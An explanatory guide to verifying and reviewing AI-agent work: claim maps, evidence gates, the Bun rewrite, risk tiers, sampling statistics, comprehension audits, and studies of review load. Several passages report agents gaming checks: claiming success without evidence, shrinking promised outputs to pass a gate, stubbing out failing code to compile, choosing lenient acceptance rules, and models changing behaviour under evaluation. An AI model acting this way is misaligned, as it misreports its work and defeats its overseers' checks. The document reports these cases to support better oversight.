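A reviewer who doubts one number in a report may have to search the whole codebase to find where it came from. A claim map avoids that search by recording the source of each claim and how it was checked. For example, the entry for "March sales were £41,200" might list the source as run 17, line 48 of `totals.py`, along with the rule that the total must be within £50 of the accounts and the actual difference of £12.

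Hans and Bilionis built a more elaborate version, called Paper-replication. The agent receives a paper's text, figures and data, but not its authors' code. It lists the paper's computational claims, writes new code to test them, and then has to record five things for each claim:

- the result it obtained
- the run that produced the result
- the code, settings and random seed, with the passages in the paper that justify them
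- a comparison with the paper's result, under an acceptance rule written beforehand
- the place in the final report where the result appears

A separate program checks that these records exist and agree before the agent can mark a claim as matched. The records include a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents. If someone edits the file later, the hash no longer matches. The program also compares hashes to catch figures that the agent copied from the paper, although it would miss a slightly altered copy.

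The agent made three attempts at each of the four papers, and each attempt took between 1.2 and 13 hours. It listed 158 claims in total and marked every one as matched, but it had chosen the acceptance rules itself. When the researchers applied their own limits to 39 numerical results, 37 passed. The other two, which the agent had marked as matched, had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

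The agent also decided what counted as a claim. For one paper, it listed eight claims in each of two attempts and 25 in the third, mainly because it treated the panels of a figure separately. For another, it chose the same type of acceptance rule in all three attempts for only five of 11 claims. Hans and Bilionis did not run the agent without the workflow, so their results don't show how much the workflow improves accuracy. The map does make a lenient rule easy to spot, because it shows the rule next to the result. Having a person write the list of claims and the limits would be safer still.

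A simpler requirement is for the agent to show evidence that it did the work at all. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave an agent eight short machine learning tasks, such as training a small model. When the only check was an instruction to reflect on and criticise its own work, the agent claimed success on all eight. None of the claims had the required evidence, which was a finished run in a tracking system and the files the run should have produced.

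Chen then added two automatic gates. The first runs before the code does and rejects acceptance criteria that are incomplete or contain placeholders. The second checks for the promised evidence afterwards. With both gates, seven of the eight tasks passed and the first gate blocked the other. The eight tasks took 26 minutes in total, compared with 24 without gates.

The improvement from none to seven probably overstates the benefit. Without the gates, the agent did not have to record its runs in the tracking system, so it may have done some of the work without leaving evidence there. Chen also ran each task only once, with a single model that is now old. The gates mainly check that evidence exists. In Chen's sample criteria, a trained model's validation loss (a measure of its error) only has to fall between 0 and 5, so a poor model could easily pass.

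An agent can pass by promising less. In one task, the agent had proposed to report eight measurements, but its code produced only five. The first gate rejected the plan, so the agent cut the list to five and passed. Dropping the other three is fine if they didn't matter, but a program that checks for promised files can't judge whether they did. A person who needed all eight would have to say so in the specification.

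Chen also tested the second gate alone. It correctly stopped two claims that lacked evidence, but Chen counts both as false claims that got through. By Chen's description, the first gate mostly saved time by not running tasks that were bound to fail the second gate.

### Use an existing program as the specification

Sometimes an older program can show what the new code should do. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

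In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the rewrite took 11 days and added more than a million lines. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model, so he is not a neutral source. But he describes the checks in detail and links several later defects to public bug reports.

Sumner began by spending about three hours with the model working out rules for translating Zig into Rust, which the model wrote up as a guide. He then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. The agents kept the structure of the original so people and AI reviewers could compare the two versions side by side. Two AI reviewers examined each change. Sumner checked whether they were catching discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself, but he does not claim to have read all of it.

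Most of the assurance came from Bun's existing tests. The developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says this was crucial in making the rewrite possible. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed, and the agents took about three and a half days to get every test passing on Linux. Sumner merged the new version once the tests passed on every platform.

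He also confirmed by hand that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. This check was sensible because the agents had earlier replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins when he told them to get the code to compile.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets. The agents translated it as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which runs in the developers' test version but is removed from the version that users receive. One of these assertions contained a call that told the development server which file to reload, so live reloading broke for some users but still worked in the test version. Checking the build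 that users will run can catch this kind of error.

Another regression came from a temporary number an agent left in the code. The original program reserved space for long filenames in blocks of 2,048, but the agent wrote 64 and noted in a comment that the number was a stand-in. That cut the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests and AI reviewers didn't stop the error, but searching the code for words like "stand-in" and "placeholder" before merging might have.

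The same bug report exposed an error that the agents had copied from the Zig version. Testing a new program against the old one can show only that the two behave the same way, so it doesn't catch errors copied from the old one.

The 19 regressions are only those that people had found before the full release. After merging, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers with large numbers of generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner does not say how many of those faults came from the translation. Anthropic has shipped the new version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison found signs of it in his installation. That use would probably have exposed common failures, but rare ones may remain.

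The AI work before merging cost about $165,000 at standard prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Neither figure includes the years that Bun's developers had spent writing the tests. A team without such tests would have to write them first, or run the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference.

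## Choosing what to check and how closely

People who receive large amounts of agent-written work, such as Bun's million lines of Rust, can rarely read all of it closely. Sorting by risk helps them pick out the items that need a close reading, and random sampling helps them estimate how bad the rest might be.

### Sort the work by risk

Four questions do most of the sorting:

- How much harm would an error do?
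- How easily could someone undo it?
- How long will people rely on the work?
- Is there an oracle?

The answers to the first three determine L, the loss from an error that slips through.

The harm a mistake in code can do depends more on what the code affects than on its length. A mistake in a one-line change to how a billing program rounds can do more harm than one in a thousand-line prototype, because it can affect every customer and the prototype may affect nobody. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls how much a change can affect its blast radius.

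*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) illustrates reversibility by contrasting drafting an email with sending one. A team can delete a bad draft, but it can't undo sending an email, completing a trade or deleting a database. People can also reverse an error only if somebody notices it. A team can correct a wrong figure on a dashboard in a minute, but it may not be able to reverse a decision a manager based on it.

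Small errors add up over time. If a sales script misses £200 of refunds a month, a one-off monthly report is wrong by £200, but a shop that relies on the script for three years before anyone notices will have missed £7,200.

An oracle affects how much effort checking takes, but not how much harm an error would do. If it is quick and reliable, the reviewer can use it on every item instead of choosing which to check. A partial oracle is still worth running on everything, but someone has to look for the errors it can't detect.

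| Tier | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A throwaway chart, a corrected comment | Automated tests and a glance at the output |
| Sampled | Routine changes that are well tested and easy to undo | Automated tests on every item, close reading of a random sample |
| Full | A change in a program's behaviour, a number in a published report | A person reads every item and reruns any results |
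| Critical | Payments, medical decisions, anything that deletes data | As for "full", plus a second expert or an independent redo before release |

If the answers point to different tiers, the higher tier is safer. For example, a team can undo a change to a payment system in minutes, but customers may lose money in those minutes.

Practitioners recommend similar tiers. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, would automatically merge routine updates to outside libraries if they pass their checks, and would only spot-check changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. That leaves time for close review of changes that alter behaviour, touch shared interfaces or are hard to roll back. Osmani recommends a quick look and an automatic style check for a configuration change, but tests, two different AI reviewers, a security review and review by the engineer who owns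 the system for a payments change. Neither author tested whether these tiers catch more errors than giving everything the same review, and Danjou's company sells software that automates merging.

### How Meta sorts its changes

Meta has tried tiers on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer. A machine learning model scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in a live service. In the paper's example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But the unflagged changes include 40% of the harmful ones, so a low score isn't enough for approval.

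The rules also depend on where a change came from:

- For fixed, rule-based edits, engineers approve the rule once. The individual changes then need no AI review.
- For AI-written changes made from a saved prompt, Meta looks at the prompt's last 60 days. It must have caused no incidents, and engineers must have undone few of its changes. Prompts with a strong record can qualify for automatic merging if the change is among the safest 50% by score. Others have to be in the safest 20%.
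- For changes written by people, the default limit is the safest 5%.

An AI reviewer then reads the changes in the last two groups. It approves a change only if it classifies every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Some code always goes to a human reviewer, including code covered by financial-reporting law.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later undid these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common. But Meta gave RADAR the changes that were least likely to fail, so human reviewers might have had equally good results with them. Randomly assigning eligible changes to RADAR or to a human reviewer would test this, but Adams and colleagues did not do so. They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100%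 reduction would bring it to zero.

Osmani advises sorting changes by risk, not by author, whereas Meta uses both. Both matter in the cost model because L depends on the change, while q, the chance that the work is right, depends largely on who or what produced it. Reviewers can estimate q by sampling.

### What a random sample can show

As with the leap-day tests, if a share d of an agent's changes are defective, n random picks are all sound with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 5%, the chance of drawing 59 sound changes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So a reviewer who finds no defects in 59 changes can say, with 95% confidence, that the defect rate is under 5%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n clean items is:

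1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean items in a row | 95% upper bound on the defect rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If n checks find no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can't rule out a rate of 3%. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, uses a stricter bound, with a tail probability of 0.025 instead of 0.05. This raises the error-free sample needed to show a rate under 5% from 59 to 72, and under 1% from 299 to 368.

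If one of the 59 items is defective, the upper bound on the defect rate rises to about 7.8%. To support a claim of "under 5%" with one defect, the reviewer needs a sample of 93. The reviewer should choose the sample size before starting, because someone who finds a defect, draws another 59 items and reports only the second batch will make a bad producer look good.

None of this certifies an individual item. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 changes out of a batch of 200. If the batch contains one bad change, the chance of finding it is 20/200, or 10%. If it contains ten, the chance of finding at least one is:

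1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66%

That is often enough to reveal that the producer has a problem. But on average the reviewer finds only one of the ten bad changes, leaving nine in the batch. If the batch had only one bad change, the reviewer would have to read 190 of the 200 changes to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Sampling therefore measures a producer's quality, but a good result doesn't justify skipping the check on a dangerous item. In the earlier cost model, if an agent is right 99% of the time and an error loses 1,000 hours, the expected total time for delegating is 10.5 hours without a check and 7.7 hours with the one-hour check. Sampling is also impractical for ruling out very rare disasters, because showing that fewer than one change in 10,000 causes one takes about 30,000 checked changes without a disaster.

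Checking a sample of the work helps a team decide which review tier that type of work belongs in. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends recording error rates and how often reviewers accept faulty work, then using those records to move work between tiers. Moving work back to closer review should be routine, because teams under pressure tend to delegate more over time. A team should also start a new sample when it changes the model or the prompt, because the old sample came from a different setup.

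### When a sample misleads

The formula assumes that the reviewer draws items at random. Reviewers who choose the items may prefer short ones, which may have fewer defects than average. Suppose a batch has 150 short changes, three of them bad, and 50 long ones, ten of them bad. The overall defect rate is 6.5%, but a reviewer who reads only short changes will estimate about 2%. Choosing the items with a random number generator avoids this bias. Reviewers can also check items that look suspicious, but they should leave these extra items out of the estimate.

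The formula is also valid only if the check catches every defect. If the check misses a share m of them, the true upper bound is the calculated one divided by 1 − m. The one-hour check from the cost model misses 60% of defects, so finding none in 59 items supports only the claim that the defect rate is under 12.4%.

Reviewers may not notice that their check is weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests one reason is that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is faulty. A team can estimate m by planting known defects in a few items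 and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Finally, the agent must not behave differently when someone is sampling its work. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models detected that they were under evaluation, and others in which models adjusted their behaviour on tests. These experiments took place in controlled settings, and routine code review may not trigger the same behaviour. The reviewer can still easily guard against it by drawing the sample after the agent has finished, so that nothing in the task shows which items a person will read.

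### How much review AI projects get

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how closely people review code in open-source AI projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared those from the first quarter of 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. They identified AI use from traces such as tool signatures, agents' accounts and branch names.

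| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | n/a | 71% | n/a | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The comment figures cover only pull requests that a person reviewed. The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters, with or without AI.

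The share of ordinary pull requests reviewed by a human hardly changed. The gap in this share between those with and without detected AI use disappears when repositories are weighted according to their number of active contributors. The large fall for high-volume accounts also depends on which repositories are in the data. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

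The drop in comments per line is clearer, but it has more than one possible cause. Judging from the monthly figures for pull requests without detected AI use, reviewers left about 1.4 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 to 600 lines. Roughly two thirds of the drop therefore comes from larger changes, and one third from fewer comments on each. Reviewers may be reading less carefully, or the extra lines may need little comment, since the line counts include automatically generated files.

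Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully or not at all. Traces of AI use were found in 17% of submitted pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but that is a minimum, so the "no AI" group must contain some AI-written code. Habits in public projects may also differ from those inside AI companies, which are the paper's main concern.

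### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling what people understand as well as what they submit. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work that may span many pull requests, such as a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to cram.

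The meeting is like a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or generate answers. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one of them must have understood it when they approved the work. There are three tiers of required understanding:

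| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The internal workings of AI models, which nobody in the industry fully understands |

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team must stop developing the work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the contributors fix the gap and the auditors confirm the fix. A whole unit can lose its permission to release anything after repeated failures. Contributors can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, partly so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

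A fictional example in the paper shows what an audit might add to code review. A team has built a program that compares versions of an AI model and promotes the best. People reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed. The team's lead tells the auditors that the program excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An aborted run could therefore score higher than a completed one, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

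Some evidence suggests that unaided questions can expose such gaps. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 32 beginning students succeeded on only 32.5% of tasks that tested their understanding of AI-generated code. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a research summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that using AI nearly halved the odds of explaining code correctly. But nobody has yet tried the audits, and beginners' results are a poor guide to how researchers at an AI company would do.

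The proposed pilot of at least 22 audits would take an estimated 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company's staff, not counting onboarding and setting up access. That is about 52 hours per audit, which would add about 4% to the hours for work that occupied five people for six weeks. However, the auditors need to know as much as specialists in the field, and such people are scarce.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If contributors would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits, or about 4,700 hours at the pilot's rate. Passing all 17 audits is also only weak evidence that failures are rare, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 16%.

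Even a perfect audit would show only that people understand their work, not that the work is right, so a reviewer would still have to check the results. In the paper's other fictional example, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, reruns the test with a new random seed and publishes the second result. The engineer can list possible causes of the swing but can't justify excluding the first run. The team still passes the audit, because the authors treat this as an error of scientific judgement and leave it to recommendations.

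Osmani argues in *comprehension debt* that understanding the code matters for correctness because nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought to specify. The example is an interface in which items turn completely transparent when a user drags them. Someone who understands the code might anticipate that fault. This is a good reason to use audits alongside tests, though nobody has yet measured how many faults audits would prevent.

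It is also unclear who could run the audits independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work itself. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

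## Reviewing a code change written by an agent

Some changes need a close reading even if the agent did well in earlier samples. The reviewer can save time by checking a change's purpose before looking for bugs, since rejecting the change for its purpose may take a minute, while finding a bug can take an hour.

### The steps, on one example

An online shop's checkout fails whenever the payment company is slow to reply, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent submits a pull request with the title "Retry payments after a timeout". It changes 640 lines in 41 files, and every test passes. This function does the main work:

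```python
def charge(order, provider):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return provider.charge(order.card, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            continue
    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)
```

Here `provider` is the payment company. If it doesn't reply within 30 seconds, the function stops waiting and sends the request again, up to three times in total.

Before looking at any code, the reviewer finds the stated purpose of the change, preferably in the original request, because the agent's summary mostly describes what the code does. The reviewer then writes down what should be true after the change. If the change retries slow payments, for example, a customer whose payment is slow should still get the order and pay for it only once. The condition about paying once is in neither the request nor the summary. It is easier to think of before reading the function,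 because the retry code looks reasonable.

A reviewer can start by checking whether the change is needed. The payment company's software may already have a setting for safe retries, or a colleague may have submitted the same fix yesterday. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most of the rejections came from duplicates, failing builds or tests, and reviewers who abandoned the pull request. A reviewer can spot a duplicate without reading the code. Suppose the shop does need this fix.

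Next, the reviewer checks which tests the agent added, altered or removed. The agent added one, in which a fake payment company times out once and then accepts the payment, and removed none. It also altered an old test that required the shop to send exactly one payment request after a timeout. The new version allows up to three. The code change is meant to send more requests, so the edit to the test may be legitimate, but the reviewer should find out why the old rule existed. Running the old tests on the new code quickly lists every tested rule that a change breaks.

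Then the reviewer picks the path where a mistake would do the most harm and follows it by hand, using real numbers. In this change, that is the path the money takes. For a £40 order:

1. The shop asks the payment company for £40 and waits 30 seconds.
2. The company takes £40 from the customer's card, but its reply takes 35 seconds.
3. The shop has already stopped waiting, so the function sends a second request.
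4. The company takes another £40 and replies in two seconds. The function reports success.

The customer has paid £80. If all three replies are late, the customer pays £120 and sees a message that the payment failed. The code wrongly treats a late reply as proof that no money moved.

The agent's test missed this because the fake company in it never takes money when it times out. The agent made the same assumption in the test as in the code. So the reviewer should also try inputs that the tests omit, starting with a fake company that takes the payment and then times out. The total should be £40, but it comes to £80. Other inputs worth trying are three timeouts in a row, a card that the bank declines on the second attempt, and a customer who clicks "pay" twice.

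One common fix is to send the same unique code with every attempt at a payment, so that the payment company can recognise a repeat. The reviewer has to confirm in the company's documentation or test system that it does this. A simulated version of the company's service can't confirm it, because the simulation does whatever its author programmed it to do.

Finally, the reviewer should reject any change that is too large to follow, and can do so at any point, even before reading it. The function above takes up seven of the 640 lines, and most of the others rename a class throughout the project. The agent can submit the renaming separately.

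This order is based on common sense, not on an experiment, but it fits what reviewers say they want. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries who had reviewed code. Most did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. Their willingness to review depended on whether the change had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues point out that even a correct change can be hard to review without these, because the reviewer then has to supply them.

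### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Reviewing code was slow long before agents. In the formal inspections at IBM that Michael Fagan described in 1976, a small team went through a program together in a meeting. Recommended speeds since then have rarely gone much above about 200 lines an hour, and at that speed the shop's pull request would take more than three hours to review. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, who studied code review at Microsoft in 2013, found that the main difficulty was understanding the change.

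When agents write code, there can be more changes to review and each can take more effort, and reviewers can respond by doing less. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month at half an hour each, or 50 hours in total. If the number of changes doubles and each takes 20% longer to review properly, or 36 minutes, the team needs 120 hours. If it still has only 50, reviewers can cut the average review to 15 minutes, or review 83 changes properly and leave the other 117 unread.

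The team's timesheets show 50 hours in both months, so a manager who looks only at hours would conclude that agents had added no review work. A manager who looks at how quickly changes merge might even think review had become easier. Most published figures are incomplete in the same way, since they measure only one or two of the three effects.

### One company over 28 months

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

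The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Part of the increase came from having more active developers rather than from AI. The average active developer submitted about 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at around half.

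These percentages don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the table applies the percentages to both numbers. The figures are approximate.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

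People commented on more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew much faster, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

The median pull request at this company grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Approving a one-line fix without comment may be reasonable, but since changes were getting larger, it seems unlikely that reviewers stopped commenting because there was less to comment on.

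Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to being merged or closed than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

The wait for a thorough review also grew. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth once took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests eased in early 2026, but only because fewer got a thorough human review.

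He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. Authors opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their work on repairs.

### What the company's records can and can't show

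The researchers mainly use a staggered difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 27 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the researchers attribute only the increase from 22 to 27, about 23%, to AI. The comparison is staggered because developers started at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from events that affected the whole company.

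This is fairly strong evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 46% above the old level by April 2026 in the researchers' preferred estimate. Estimates of the average effect range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The comparison also assumes that developers who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues, which could be wrong because nobody assigned the tools at random.

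The evidence for the review figures is weaker because they are totals for one company over time, with no similar company for comparison. In the same period, the company grew and started sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The records can't show how much human review would have fallen if managers had instead hired more reviewers or told people to submit less.

The 20% delay may partly reflect developers using AI for harder tasks, in ways that the adjustments for author, month and size don't capture. The figure also measures elapsed time, not effort. A pull request that waits in someone's inbox overnight takes 12 hours longer, but the reviewer does no extra work.

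The revert rate can't show that the unreviewed code was sound, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The double-charging bug could run for months before anyone traced the complaints to it, and by then a developer would probably fix the function instead of reverting the whole change. He et al. had no data on production incidents or undetected defects, and claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

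The company was also unusually well suited to adopting AI, because it did not limit AI spending and had many new repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

Meta has had similar growth in volume. Adams and colleagues report that over a year the number of changes per developer rose 51%, and the number of lines per human-submitted change rose 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. They also report, without giving figures, that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. This is evidence of more work and longer waits, but it doesn't show whether a typical AI-written change takes more effort to review.

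### Whether each change takes more effort

Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, come closer to measuring effort. The authors work at Google and studied a large technology company that they don't name, with 3.52 million code changes between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools recorded which characters came from AI as developers wrote the code, so the researchers did not have to guess. For changes in the programming language C++, they compared AI-generated with human-written work:

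| Outcome | AI-generated relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Comment threads that block merging until someone resolves them | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

Tran and colleagues describe these comparisons as unadjusted, and the AI-generated changes were much larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33. Size alone could account for the extra comments. If comments rose in proportion to median size, there would be 2.7 times as many, but there were only 1.39 times as many. Reviewers have more work whatever the cause, but if the cause is size, asking the agent for smaller changes should help more than being especially suspicious of AI-written code.

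The AI-generated changes received nearly twice as many blocking comments but had fewer reverts. Tran and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers and automated checks caught the serious errors before merging. If so, the low revert rate depends on the review effort and does not justify reducing it. Another possible explanation is that AI-generated changes contained a larger share of new code. Fewer existing features depend on new code, so mistakes in it may be less likely to force an urgent revert.

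Counting reverts also misses gradual increases in resource use. Over the year, computing use grew about 5% more in mostly AI-generated functions than in mostly human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. The AI-generated code contained roughly twice as many loops and relied less on the standard library, which programmers have already optimised. A reviewer looking for bugs would probably approve such code because it gives the right answers.

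Software can take over some of this work. Dependencies between files and unnecessary copying of data accounted for 82% of the extra warnings that automatic analysis raised about AI-generated code. If the agent has to clear these warnings before submitting, the reviewer doesn't have to comment on them. In a test on 50 functions, naming the targeted inefficiencies in the instructions cut the average number of warnings only slightly, from 1.26 to 1.12, so the analysis would still have to run on every change.

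Studies of public GitHub projects disagree about whether agents' code takes more effort to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although those from all five merged faster on average. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that agents' pull requests merge faster, but with less discussion, even per line of code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference. Some agents mostly get simple, well-defined tasks such as updating documentation, which could explain some of the fast merges.

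The effort to review each change has probably increased modestly, partly because the changes are larger. The evidence that the number of changes has increased is much stronger.

None of these studies measures the checking that developers do before they submit an agent's work. An older experiment included it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do some of their work with AI tools and some without. Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial timed whole tasks, so the result combines checking with prompting, waiting and fixing.

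METR's first trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, which probably makes the estimated speedup too low. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

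### How often people review agents' changes on GitHub

Estimates of the share of AI-written pull requests that nobody reviews range from 2% to 79%, mostly because researchers count different things.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found that 61% of agents' pull requests got no review from a person or an AI system, but many of these were in projects where people review few pull requests of any kind. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests got no review, compared with 35% of the people's.

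In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) counted merged pull requests that no person except the author had reviewed or commented on. They separated pull requests that people wrote with AI and submitted themselves from those that agents submitted through their own accounts.

| What the figure counts | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No review by a person or AI (Duma and colleagues, shared projects) | 29% | 35% |
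| No review by a person (calculated from the same data) | 70% | 69% |
| Merged with no human review (*3100 Opinions*, average across projects) | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Merged with no response from another person, submitted by a person (Gao and colleagues) | 79% | 20% |
| Merged with no response from another person, submitted by an agent's account (Gao and colleagues) | 2% | 20% |

The last two rows probably differ so much because of who counts as the author. When a developer submits an agent's code from their own account, they count as the author, so their reading of it isn't a review. If the agent submits the code from its own account, a single comment from the same developer counts as a review, even though one person may have looked at the code in both cases.

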